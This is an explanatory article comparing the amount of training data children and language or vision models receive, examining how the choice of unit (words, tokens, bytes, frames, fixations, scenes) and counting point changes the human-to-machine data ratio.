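# Choosing Units for Comparing Human and Machine Training Data

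## Why the unit decides who has seen more data

Researchers compare human and machine training data to learn how much experience a person and an AI model each need in order to learn something, and the answer depends on the unit. By the age of four, a child has heard about 1.9 × 10^7 (19 million) words. Developers train the largest language models on more than 2 × 10^13 words, roughly a million times as many. But by a common estimate, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized, the child's optic nerves have carried about 10^14 bytes to the brain by that age, about the same number of bytes as the models' training text takes up on disk.

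Switching from words to bytes does not close the gap by itself. Typed out, 19 million words fill about 10^8 bytes, still a million times less than the model's text. The gap closes because the second count covers sight instead of hearing, and because it measures the signal in a nerve, whereas the first counts words that someone had already picked out of the sound. Choosing a unit therefore also involves choosing a sense and a point at which to measure it, and a ratio quoted without those choices can be used to argue that either the human or the model has seen more data.

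### Basic terms

Training data is the material a learner learns from. For a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, it is mostly text. During training, the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. A procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. DeepSeek reports 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The number of parameters measures the model's size, which a developer can vary while holding the data fixed. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes four models that differ nearly tenfold in size but learned from the same 22 trillion tokens.

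A token is the piece of text a language model reads at one step. It may be a whole word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of them. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training run of 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that any of the other tokenizers tested would have split the same text into more than 15 trillion.

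A bit is a choice between two possibilities, such as 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, which can take 256 values, enough for one letter of English text. As units of storage, both measure how much space data takes up. A file with the letter "a" repeated a million times takes up a million bytes, but a reader learns almost nothing from it after the first line.

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, so comparing two learners requires holding them to the same level. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, points out that researchers often test models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of support. A million-to-one ratio of words can be read as a ratio of efficiency, rather than just of inputs, only once someone has shown that both learners can do the same thing.

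### The reference child and the reference corpus

The worked examples use one child and one body of text. The child is four years old and has been awake for 16,000 hours, about eleven a day, or 5.76 × 10^7 seconds. Over that time, 1.9 × 10^7 words is about 1,200 an hour, and 10^14 bytes is about 1.7 million a second. The word count is a mid-range estimate. Frank estimates that the speech around a child ranges from about 10^5 words a month where adults talk little to about 10^6 where they talk a great deal, or 4.8 × 10^6 to 4.8 × 10^7 words by the fourth birthday.

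The reference corpus (a corpus is a collection of text) holds 3 × 10^13 tokens, which is about 2.25 × 10^13 words or 10^14 bytes. That is large but realistic for 2026. DeepSeek trained its two V4 models on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, and akmaier's newsletter article *Xiaomi at the Trillion-Parameter Table* gives 27 trillion for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The K2 Team used 22 trillion for most of its models and 15.1 trillion for its flagship. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 17 trillion, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is at the low end with 8.2 trillion. The highest figure, 36 trillion for a small model in the Qwen3 family, is slightly older and comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). The reference corpus therefore represents the top of the disclosed range. Using A.X K2's figure instead would shrink the child's deficit in words by a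 factor of nearly four.

All of these are open models, meaning that their developers published the parameters. Developers who publish the parameters don't have to publish the size of the training data, and *synthetic pretraining tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists it as "undisclosed" for xAI's Grok-1. Frank noted in 2023 that many companies keep this number secret for closed models. He was then using a figure of 5 × 10^11 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, a sixtieth of the reference corpus, and the child's side of the ratio has not changed since.

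The conversions also need checking. The reference corpus has 10^14 bytes and 3 × 10^13 tokens, or 3.3 bytes per token. The Motif 3 developers tested five tokenizers on samples of text and got between 4.5 and 5.7 bytes per token for English. The only results below 3.5 were for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, counted 3.71 trillion tokens, 3.32 trillion words, 21.32 trillion bytes and 2.95 billion documents in the web pages used to train its OLMo 2 models. That is 5.7 bytes and 0.9 words per token. At those rates, the reference corpus would hold 1.7 × 10^14 bytes and 2.7 × 10^13 words.

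An error of that size is negligible when the ratio is a million, but it matters to the claim that the child's data and the corpus are equal in bytes. If the corpus were 1.7 × 10^14 bytes, the child's total would be about 60 percent of it. A byte ratio of one half or two is therefore too close to one to show which is larger.

### Where on the path the count falls

Suppose a parent points to a cup and says "the cup is hot." Most of the sound and light in the room never reaches the child. The rest triggers receptors, the cells in the inner ear and at the back of the eye that turn sound and light into electrical signals. Nerves carry a reduced version of these signals to the brain. Each eye has roughly a hundred million receptors but only about a million nerve fibres to carry their signals. The child may be paying attention to the cup or to the dog. A week later, the child may or may not remember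 that the cup can burn.

An investigator can count at any of these points, and the results differ greatly. If the sentence lasts a second and a half, a modest recording of it, with 16,000 two-byte measurements a second, takes 48,000 bytes. The typed sentence takes 14 bytes. A listener might remember one fact from it.

The figure of 10^14 bytes measures data at the nerve. The 1.9 × 10^7 words are harder to place on the path. Researchers count the speech that people produce around the child, whether or not the child is listening, which puts the count at the start of the path. But they count it in words, and sound becomes words only for a listener who can recognise them, which a newborn cannot yet do.

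A model's text also goes through a series of steps, but people select it before the model reads anything. *OLMo* (2024) lists the Allen Institute's steps for an earlier model: filter the raw web pages by language, quality and content, remove duplicates, mix the sources, and split the result into tokens. *Dolma* (2024), the institute's description of that model's corpus, reports that removing repeated web addresses took out 53.2 percent of documents and removing identical documents took out 14.9 percent of the remainder, which left about 40 percent of the original documents.

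A token count depends on the stage at which someone takes it. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a starting pool of 9 trillion tokens and a training mix of 6 trillion. Filtering cut its web pages by two thirds when counted in documents but by only 45 percent when counted in tokens, so the severity of a filter also depends on the unit. The K2 Team warns that the token counts in its lists of public datasets give the stock prepared for mixing, not the number of tokens the models trained on.

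Synthetic text, which other language models write, makes training data even harder to count. It supplies about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's training. One model wrote 800 billion tokens of solutions to mathematics problems from a set of roughly 250 million, and another wrote 424 billion. Rewriting solutions as study guides and dialogues added about 2 trillion more. It is accurate to describe the result either as 3.3 trillion tokens of mathematics or as 250 million problems presented in several ways.

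The count also depends on whether it includes repeats. Unique data counts each item once, while exposures count every time the learner meets it. If a model reads one trillion unique tokens four times, it has had four trillion exposures, but a reader told only that it "trained on four trillion tokens" can't know how many were unique. For a child, the hundredth reading of a picture book adds exposures but no new text. The reference child's 1.9 × 10^7 words are exposures.

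| Point on the path | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sound and light in the surroundings | Raw web pages and other files |
| Intake | Signals in the receptors | Text left after filtering and removal of duplicates |
| Transmission | Signals in the nerves | Tokens in the training mix |
| Use | What the child attends to | Tokens read, repeats included |
| Retention | What the child still knows later | What the trained parameters preserve |

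The rows correspond only loosely. A child selects by looking and attending, after the nerve signal has started, whereas developers select the model's data in advance. The popular byte comparison therefore compares a child's largely unselected nerve signal with text that people have already filtered. Counting the raw web pages instead would probably at least double the model's total.

### What a comparison has to state

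Nobody can check a ratio of human to machine data until its author has stated five things.

1. The ability to be explained. A ratio that holds for grammar need not hold for general knowledge, and much of a modern corpus serves skills that no four-year-old has. In the mix from which the K2 Team developed its final ones, code and mathematical reasoning took up nearly 38 percent of the tokens.
2. The learner. By Frank's rough upper bound a literate 20-year-old has met 4 × 10^8 words, about twenty times the reference child's total. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*, trained small models on 150 million tokens, an amount they call comparable to a human's. Their yardstick is a college-aged person with about 350 million words, and they put the models at a little under half of that. The sum sets tokens against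 words; at three quarters of a word per token the share is about a third. Measured against the reference child, the same models had six times too much.
3. The channel. Heard speech, sight and touch give different totals, and adding them up requires a common unit. Houghton and colleagues themselves warn that it may mislead to compare a model's tokens with a person's, since people meet language in a rich context and the models see only text.
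4. The point on the path where the count falls, and whether repeats count.
5. The start and the end. Counting from birth leaves out evolution, which Frank lists among the possible reasons why children need so little. Counting from a model's first training step leaves out whatever the writers of its synthetic text had learned from corpora of their own. The end is just as easy to blur: K2-Horizon's flagship read another 1.9 trillion tokens in a later stage, after the 15.1 trillion that make up its usual figure.

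### What the ratio is for

The right choice among these depends on the purpose. To judge a learning algorithm, both learners need to receive as nearly as possible the same input, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the data. Frank cites the BabyLM challenge as an effective design for comparing model architectures. Its organisers ask entrants to train models on curated sets of 10^7 or 10^8 words. He also worries that even the best architecture might fail without good data, such as coherent talk about what is in front of the speakers.

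A researcher who counts words can ask how children learn language from so few. Frank offers three possible answers, which may all be true together: structure that evolution built in, rich sensory experience, and the social, interactive character of the speech children hear. A researcher who counts bytes from the eye treats sensory experience as data rather than as an explanation, which removes part of what Frank set out to explain. That may be the correct way to count, but we can't tell from the byte count alone, because a large visual signal might contribute very little to learning words.

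The same reservation applies to arguments about what AI systems lack. If the eye delivers as many bytes in four years as the largest corpora contain, a model trained only on text has missed an enormous amount of input, but that input would not necessarily teach it the abilities it lacks. Finding out requires training a model on that input and testing it for those abilities.

A developer who worries about running out of good text needs to know how much unique text remains after filtering. For this purpose, the child's total is useful only as evidence that a learner can manage with far fewer words.

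## Counting language in words and tokens

Nobody has a complete record of the words a child has heard, so every total is an estimate from a sample. Researchers record a child for some hours, count the words, and multiply the hourly rate by the number of hours the child has been awake. Published totals for children of the same age differ by a factor of ten or more. Some of that difference exists because some households talk far more than others, but much of it comes from researchers' choices about which hours to record and which speech to count.

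### From a recording to a total

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates how many words a child hears, using recordings of 42 children that other researchers had transcribed by hand. Adults spoke to these children at an average rate of 1,537 words an hour. At twelve waking hours a day, or about 365 a month, a child hears about 561,000 words a month, or 2.7 × 10^7 by the fourth birthday. The amount differs by a factor of 1.71 for each standard deviation from the average, so four-year-olds within one standard deviation could have heard anything from 1.6 × 10^7 to 4.6 × 10^7 words.

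The calculation assumes that adults talk as much around a three-year-old as around a baby. Frank checked this against four other collections of recordings and found no significant change in the hourly rate between 8 and 36 months. There is no such check for extending the rate to school age.

Some of those 42 children come from the best-known count, Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1995 book on American families. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) takes a range of 10 to 33 million words by age three from the book. According to Linguistic Discovery's *How much should you talk to your toddler?*, Hart and Risley assumed a 100-hour week, or about 14 waking hours a day. On that assumption, their range works out to about 640 to 2,100 words an hour. At any given hourly rate, a 14-hour day yields 27 percent more words than the reference child's 11-hour day.

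People also drop qualifications when they cite figures. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, cite Hart and Risley for "at most around" 10 million words a year. In their introduction, they give the same figure without "at most", as the amount an English-learning child receives. Someone who read only the introduction would assume that every child hears as much as children in the most talkative homes.

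The reference child's total comes from Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who counted words automatically in all-day recordings. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, cite their figure of roughly 13,000 words a day, which comes to 19.0 million words in four years.

Frank's 2023 bounds come to about 6 × 10^6 and 6 × 10^7 words by age five. He calls the upper bound soft. One of his sources for it is the Speechome project, described in *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The project's investigators put cameras and microphones in every room of one apartment and recorded three years of life around one infant. They transcribed more than 3,000 hours of speech from 140,000 hours of audio. This measures one household very well, but it can't show how much people talk in other households.

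Frank's upper bound for a literate 20-year-old, 4 × 10^8 words, includes reading. It combines 2 × 10^8 words of speech with ten to fifteen years of reading two or three books a week. At 10^5 words a book, the reading adds about 10^7 words a year. Without the reading, and in a home with little talk, the estimate is about 3 × 10^7 words.

### Why the totals differ

Most large samples now depend on LENA, a small recorder that a child wears all day, with software that estimates the number of adult words without transcribing them. *Growing Up in a Digital World* used it with 84 two-year-olds and found a mean of 17,267 adult words a day, ranging from 4,228 to 34,418. Over four years, that range would be 6.2 × 10^6 to 5.0 × 10^7 words, almost exactly Frank's bounds for that age.

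Extrapolating from single days in this way exaggerates the lasting differences between families. One family's count can differ by a few hundred to 14,000 words from one day to another, so a quiet day of recording doesn't mean that a child has had four quiet years. The software also makes mistakes about who is speaking, and it can't distinguish a parent talking to the child from a parent talking on the phone.

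Short recordings have a different bias, because investigators tend to visit when something is going on. *Word Segmentation Cues in German Child-Directed Speech* uses 7.5 hours of recorded play, reading, meals and baths, which contain 16,474 words, or about 2,200 an hour. That is nearly twice the hourly rate of 13,000 words spread over an eleven-hour day. The paper treats the 7.5 hours as roughly one day's input, so it does not assume that a small child spends every waking hour in conversation.

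Whether to count speech that the child only overhears affects the total more than any other decision. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* reports that children in every group heard more speech between adults than speech addressed to them. *Children Learn Best From Their Peers* gives minutes of speech per hour for children of the Shipibo-Konibo, an Indigenous people of the Peruvian Amazon, alongside earlier figures for Tseltal Mayan children in Mexico and children who hear Yélî Dnye in Papua New Guinea. The table converts these minutes to words over the reference child's 16,000 hours, at an assumed 150 words a minute.

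| Community | Addressed to the child (minutes per hour) | Surrounding speech (minutes per hour) | Addressed words by age four | Surrounding words by age four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipibo-Konibo | 3.9 | 16.3 | 9.4 × 10^6 | 3.9 × 10^7 |
| Tseltal | 3.6 | 21.1 | 8.7 × 10^6 | 5.1 × 10^7 |
| Yélî Dnye | 3.1 | 35.9 | 7.5 × 10^6 | 8.6 × 10^7 |

The three groups differ little in how much people speak to children. But for a child who hears Yélî Dnye, the choice of column changes the total by a factor of eleven, and the larger number is well above Frank's upper bound. The researchers advise caution in comparing the communities. Estimates of speech addressed to Tsimane' children in Bolivia go even lower, down to about half a minute an hour. At the same speaking rate, that would be little more than a million words in four years.

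Some evidence suggests that overheard speech belongs in the count. Foushee and Srinivasan (2024), in *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words*, tested Tseltal infants and found that they knew common nouns, as well as greeting terms they could only have learned by overhearing. Overheard words therefore can't be valued at zero in every case, though this finding doesn't establish that they teach as much as words spoken to the child.

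Counts of adult words also leave out speech from other children. Of the 3.9 minutes of speech an hour addressed to Shipibo-Konibo children, 1.8 came from other children, so counting only adults would miss nearly half. Including the child's own talk would raise the total further, by about 18 percent in the sample of 84 two-year-olds. Audio recordings also miss the sign language a deaf child receives.

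### From words to tokens

Linguists use "token" to mean one occurrence of a word and "type" to mean a distinct word. "The dog saw the cat" has five tokens but four types, because "the" occurs twice. Frank's 561,000 "tokens" a month are word occurrences, so counting them as model tokens would understate the child's total by about a quarter.

The proper way to convert words to tokens is to count both in a sample of the text, using a given tokenizer, and divide the number of words by the number of tokens. Dividing a word count by this words-per-token rate gives the number of tokens. The reference child's 1.9 × 10^7 words become 2.5 × 10^7 tokens at 0.75 words per token, or 2.1 × 10^7 at the 0.9 words per token of OLMo 2's web pages.

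For talk with children, both rates are probably wrong. Frank trained models on 24 million words (about 47 million tokens) from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children. That is 0.51 words per token, which would give the reference child 3.7 × 10^7. Punctuation is probably part of the reason, because every full stop counts as a token and sentences in this kind of speech are short. Chang and Bergen found an average of 4.5 tokens per sentence in CHILDES, compared with 15.1 in the books and encyclopaedia articles they trained their own models on.

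The token count also depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary, which is a fixed stock of pieces. The tokenizer splits any word that isn't in the stock. Houghton and colleagues built a tokenizer with 8,192 pieces, while large commercial models commonly have a hundred thousand or more. Splitting affects even simple words. Chang and Bergen's tokenizer kept whole 611 of the 651 items they took from a standard checklist of what small children say.

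Counting words in both human and machine data avoids the tokenizer, but requires deciding what counts as a word. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, give the example of a child who says "I ran." A listener would credit the child with the verb "to run," but a program that matches strings of letters would not match "ran" to "run." Transcribers also have to decide whether to count names, noises and mumbling. Removing those from the German recordings cut the total by 11 percent, from 16,474 words to 14,660.

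Words are an even less stable unit across languages. The single Turkish word *evlerimizden* means "from our houses," so a Turkish-speaking child can receive the same message in a third as many words as an English-speaking child. Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so the count depends on where a researcher or program puts the boundaries. Counting tokens doesn't solve this, because the tokenizer also treats languages differently, as shown by the low number of bytes per token for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

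Comparing the child's words directly with the corpus's tokens raises the ratio from 1.2 million to 1.6 million. This difference would not change conclusions about the largest models. But an error of a third, or of a half with CHILDES text, matters in an experiment meant to give a model the same amount of language as a child.

### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript of "the cup is hot" would be the same whether the sentence was shouted or murmured, and whether a mother or a brother said it. A model that reads only the words therefore doesn't receive the speaker's pitch. *Pitch characteristics of real-world infant-directed speech vary with pragmatic context* reports that pitch in speech to infants varies with what the speaker is doing, the perceived gender of the adult and the gender of the infant.

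Timing also carries information about the words themselves. English speakers shorten "don't" more in the common phrase "I don't know" than in the rarer "I don't go," though the word is written the same way in both. Houghton and colleagues cite this difference in shortening as evidence that people store frequent phrases whole instead of assembling them each time.

They then looked for the same kind of storage in models. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the pattern of activity that "up" produces inside a model when used as an ordinary preposition, and applied it to phrases such as "pick up." The more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary one. The effect appeared in Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on recorded sound, but also in models trained only on text, so text alone was enough to produce it. The result also complicates the word count, because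 a phrase counted as two words may be one item to the learner.

Transcripts also add spaces between words. Fluent speech has no reliable silence between words, so an infant has to work out where they begin and end. Programs that try to find words in unsegmented speech make typical mistakes, such as running "read it" together. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that used a simple program of this kind to predict false words that French infants might hear. Eleven-month-olds preferred the frequent false words to the rare ones, and did not distinguish the frequent ones from real words of the same frequency. A transcript of what these infants heard would thus list units that they did not yet have. Researchers who want to keep the sound and drop the spaces need models that learn from audio. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic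 speech and audiovisual input* (2026) reviews attempts to build them.

### Unique text and repeated passes

Suppose a developer trains a model for ten passes over 100 million words. The model gets 10^8 unique words and 10^9 exposures. Dividing these by the reference child's 1.9 × 10^7 words gives a ratio of 5 for unique words and 53 for exposures. Since the child's figure counts exposures, the like-for-like ratio is 53.

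Even so, repetition in a child's input differs from repeated passes over a model's training data. *Input and Processing Factors Affecting Infants' Vocabulary Size* reports that the average mother in its speech samples produced 396 words but only 105 different ones, so each occurred 3.7 times on average. Most of those repeats came in new sentences or at new moments, whereas another training pass repeats the same sentences in the same surrounding text. A child gets something similar from a favourite picture book, but not from ordinary conversation.

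Papers don't always report the number of passes, but readers can often calculate it. Chang and Bergen trained on 25.6 million sentence pairs, in one million steps of 128 pairs each. That is 128 million readings, or five passes, so their corpus of 852 million tokens supplied about 4.3 billion exposures.

How much are the later passes worth? Frank's models offer a partial answer. He trained 180 small ones on 18 different amounts of CHILDES text, from half a million words to 24 million, with up to 20 passes over each. He then took each model's results from the pass on which it best predicted text that it had not seen. Across these amounts the average error followed the formula

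L(D) = 2.94 + 312 × D^(−0.32),

where D is the number of unique words. The constant 2.94 is the error that no amount of text of this kind would remove. Each doubling of D multiplies the rest by 2^(−0.32), or about 0.8, and so removes a fifth of the avoidable error.

By Frank's selection rule, a model trained on 12 million words had little or nothing left to gain from rereading them within 20 passes. Giving it 12 million new words still removed another fifth of its avoidable error. The experiment did not separately measure the value of the second pass or the tenth, which may be worth nearly as much as new text. Frank also trained without weight decay, a common safeguard against memorising, so a different setup might have gained more from the repeats.

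### The ratio at four, twelve and twenty

The model text contains 2.25 × 10^13 words and the reference child heard 1.9 × 10^7, a ratio of about 1.2 million to one.

The usual source for a twelve-year-old's word count is the training set of the BabyLM challenge. According to *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024), its makers estimated that children encounter 24 to 84 million words by that age, and rounded the upper limit to 100 million. Others now use the rounded figure for the whole age group. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), for example, uses training sets of 10, 30 and 50 million words as low, middle and high estimates of a child's input, and one of 100 million words to represent early adolescence. The 100 million figure is about four times the low end of the original range and about a fifth above the high end. At the reference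 child's 13,000 words a day, the total by the twelfth birthday is 57 million words, and the ratio is about 390,000.

| Age | Low estimate (words) | Corpus divided by low estimate | High estimate (words) | Corpus divided by high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 × 10^6 | 4.7 million | 4.8 × 10^7 | 470,000 |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 940,000 | 8.4 × 10^7 | 270,000 |
| 20 | 3 × 10^7 | 750,000 | 4 × 10^8 | 56,000 |

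The figures for ages four and twenty follow Frank's bounds. His high estimate for a 20-year-old may not be very high, because Houghton and colleagues give 350 million words as an average for a college-aged person, which would make the ratio 64,000. The data gap, as Frank calls it, has grown since he described it in 2023. He put it then at up to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for the most literate adults. With the reference corpus, it is about six for the reference child and nearly five for the well-read adult.

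### Whether a heard word equals a read one

All these ratios equate a word a child hears with a word in a text file, a comparison that Houghton and colleagues warn against. Houghton had already raised the objection in 2025. A person who hears "cup" may be looking at the cup, reaching for it and watching someone's face, while a model gets three letters and the text around them. If the setting supplies much of what there is to learn, a million-to-one ratio of words overstates how much more the child learns from the same amount of data, because the ratio leaves out the data in the setting.

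Chang and Bergen's results support this. They compared when models and children learn the words on the checklist. How often a word occurs accounted for 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when models learned it, but only about one percent in children. Children learned words for concrete things earlier, but the models did not. Counting exposures alone therefore predicts when a model will learn a word far better than it predicts when a child will.

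The words a child hears do not all contribute equally to learning. Frank fitted a statistical model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in which the odds that a child says a given word rise with age raised to a power, κ. If every exposure counted the same, κ would be 1, and a child with a tenth more experience would have odds a tenth higher. Frank estimated κ at between 10.6 and 13.3. At 11.5, a tenth more experience triples the odds. For the small language models he trained on CHILDES, κ was near 1.

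On this account, a toddler may need to hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. Adding the words both children hear into one total gives early and late exposures the same weight. But the evidence comes from a model fitted to parents' reports, and some of the improvement may be in speaking rather than learning.

The argument for counting words anyway is partly practical, since people and text-trained models both receive words, and investigators can count them for both with errors that are small compared with the gap between them. Word counts also have some connection with what children learn. Research has generally found that children whose caregivers talk to them more do better on measures of language, and Coffey and Snedeker's *How strong is the relationship between caregiver speech and language development?*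 pooled 71 studies of this relationship, with 4,760 participants. Such a correlation can't establish that the talk causes the difference, because parents and children also share genes and circumstances.

The count is more useful for studying some abilities than others. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues conclude that vocabulary depends on how much a child hears, while grammar needs generalisation and varies much less with experience. They cite six children recorded from age one to three. On average, any two of them shared fewer than 20 percent of their first 100 words, but their grammars were very similar. *Baby Scale* (2026), which reports on models trained on individual children's transcripts, adds that the composition and structure of the input need attention as well as its quantity.

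Houghton's objection is weaker for the words adults read. In Frank's high estimate for a 20-year-old, between a quarter and nearly two fifths of the words came from books. The reader met those words as text, without seeing the objects described or a speaker's face, and the model still had tens of thousands of times more words than the adult. A defender of the objection can answer that readers understand a book by drawing on years of seeing and handling the things it describes. The dispute is then about that experience, which a word count leaves out, rather than the number of words.

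## Counting images, frames and fixations

A word count leaves out what a child sees and handles, which also needs a unit. Developers of vision models count their data in images, but a child's vision doesn't arrive as separate images. Reasonable estimates of how many images a child sees in the same four years therefore range from about a million to more than a billion.

### What an image is for a model

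For a vision model, an image is a separate file, usually a photograph, which the developer scales to a fixed size and feeds in whole. Each photograph in ImageNet, a collection used in much object recognition research, has a label such as "German shepherd." The standard training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, give 14 million for the full collection.

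Larger datasets use text from the web instead of hand-made labels. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes WebLI-100B, which has 100 billion images, each with the title of its web page and the short description the page supplied. Filtering for quality and English descriptions left 5 billion images.

Training repeats most photographs many times. The network ResNeXt made 90 passes over ImageNet's standard set, which comes to 115 million exposures. Developers commonly crop, flip or recolour the photographs at random before each pass, so an exposure is rarely an exact repeat.

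Light reaches a child's eyes continuously, not as separate images. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, point out that adults take and frame photographs to suit adult eyes, while what a small child sees depends on the child's posture, position and interests. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), which compares newborn chicks with models, notes that the field has no well-established way to compare numbers of training images across animals and machines.

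### Frames, fixations and scenes

One option is to count the frames a video camera would record. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, used video from head cameras that ran at 30 frames a second. At that rate, the reference child's 5.76 × 10^7 waking seconds contain 1.7 × 10^9 frames. But the rate depends on the camera, and one running at 60 frames a second would double the total. The comparison of chicks and models gives a newborn 430,000 images in its first day, half of which it spends asleep. That is ten images per waking second, and at that rate the reference child would have seen 5.8 × 10^8 images.

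Fixations are a more natural unit because the eye takes in most of its information while it rests on one spot. At three a second, the reference child has made 1.7 × 10^8 fixations. Many were repeated looks at the same object within a minute, so they still aren't equivalent to separate photographs.

Counting distinct scenes requires a rule for when one scene ends and another begins. If a new scene starts every minute, the reference child has seen 960,000. The child has seen even fewer distinct objects. At ten new objects a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be about 15,000 by the fourth birthday.

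| Count | Reference child | Compared with ImageNet (1.28 × 10^6) | Compared with WebLI-100B (10^11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames, 30 a second | 1.7 × 10^9 | 1,350 times as many | 1/58 |
| Fixations, 3 a second | 1.7 × 10^8 | 135 times as many | 1/580 |
| Scenes, one a minute | 9.6 × 10^5 | three quarters as many | about 1/100,000 |
| Objects, ten new ones a day | 1.5 × 10^4 | about 1/90 | about 1/7 million |

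The child's total is more than a thousand times larger than ImageNet's or 90 times smaller, depending on the row. WebLI-100B is larger than the child's total on every row, although its filtered version has only about three times as many images as the child has frames. The comparison with ImageNet also changes if it counts exposures on both sides. The child's fixations are exposures, and the child has only 1.5 times as many as ResNeXt had.

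Even a small video dataset can have far more frames than objects. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) describes Toybox, a set of videos of objects, mostly toys, turning and moving. Its 21 hours of video contain about 2.3 million frames, more than the number of photographs in ImageNet's standard set, but show only 360 objects.

### How many images a five-year-old has seen

People can recognise objects in badly distorted pictures, while networks trained only on ImageNet do poorly at this. Newer networks can match people, mainly after training on far more images. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) wanted to know whether people also need that much experience, so in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* they estimated how many images children had seen.

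The researchers tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults in three experiments, two of which used distorted pictures. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise, and the participant pointed to one of 16 categories, such as dog or clock. To distort the pictures, they turned up to 35 percent of the pixels black or white in one experiment and warped the picture in the other.

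The preprint *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) estimates what its participants had seen in their lives, using waking hours from a study of sleep and fixation length from a study in which children looked at pictures. At about age five, a fixation lasted 390 milliseconds, which is a rate of 2.56 fixations a second. The preprint gives four estimates because the view often changes little from one fixation to the next.

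| A new image appears | By about age 5 | By about age 14 | By about age 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| at every fixation | 254 million | 779 million | 2,024 million |
| about every second | 85 million | 259 million | 675 million |
| about every eight seconds | 10.6 million | 32 million | 84 million |
| "every minute" | 4.2 million | 13 million | 34 million |

Two of these inputs look too high. The table gives a five-year-old 99.4 million waking seconds, or 14.7 hours a day from birth, although the researchers say that infants are awake for 11.5 hours a day. Using the reference child's eleven hours would lower every figure for age five by a quarter. The bottom row divides the number of fixations by 60, which gives a five-year-old a new image every 23 seconds. One image a minute would give 1.7 million images. Correcting either input would lower the estimate of the child's data and strengthen the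 researchers' conclusion that children need relatively little.

The 4- to 6-year-olds recognised distorted pictures better than the two networks trained only on ImageNet, VGG-19 and ResNeXt. Those networks had 95 million and 115 million exposures, similar to the child's total when counted at one image a second, but were 15 to 30 percent less robust. SWAG, the network with the most data, came within two percentage points of the 13- to 15-year-olds. It had 7.2 billion exposures, about nine times as many as the teenagers even if every fixation counts as a new image.

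For another network, BiT-M, the comparison depends on whether repeated images count. BiT-M trained on 14 million images and did about as well as a six- or seven-year-old. A child of that age would also have seen about 14 million images, at one new image every eight seconds. (The published paper bases this match on one image a second, but the preprint's table supports it only at one every eight seconds.) But BiT-M made 30 passes over its images, for 420 million exposures, more than the number of fixations the child had made.

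BiT-M was also about as robust as SWSL, a network that had 67 times as many unique images but only 2.3 times as many exposures. Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that exposures matter more than unique images, perhaps because random alterations make each pass slightly different. This is weak evidence because it compares only two networks, which also differ in other ways.

The test may slightly favour people, because it included only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. People and networks can also reach similar scores in different ways. Some pictures combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's shape with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the youngest children chose the shape 88 percent of the time, while the networks did so 8 to 57 percent of the time.

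Huber and colleagues call their calculation rough and offer several explanations for the gap. People choose where to look, so their fixations may be more informative than random photographs from the web. Evolution may have prepared the visual system. People may also recombine what they have seen while dreaming or imagining, in which case a count of what reached the eyes would understate their training data.

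Children also did better in other experiments. Ayzenberg and Lourenco showed 128 children aged three to five outlines of objects for 100 to 300 milliseconds each, and the models they tested rarely matched the four- and five-year-olds. The journal version, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children*, reports that models matched children only after receiving more examples of objects than a child could experience. In a statement from Temple University (2025), Ayzenberg called the human visual system "far more data efficient than current AI." That judgement depends on whether repeated views of one object count as separate examples.

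Giving people and networks the same images avoids having to estimate a lifetime total. *Comparing supervised learning dynamics* (2024) did this, with the same feedback for both, and found that the networks needed about as much data as people. People could apply what they learned to new images immediately, whereas the networks first learned details specific to the training images and only later generalised. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people always need fewer images, though it covers learning during one task and not the years of seeing that come before it.

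### Why successive frames are not independent

A child looking at a cup sees almost the same thing in one frame as in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, so the second frame adds much less information than a new photograph would. Statisticians describe this loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate.

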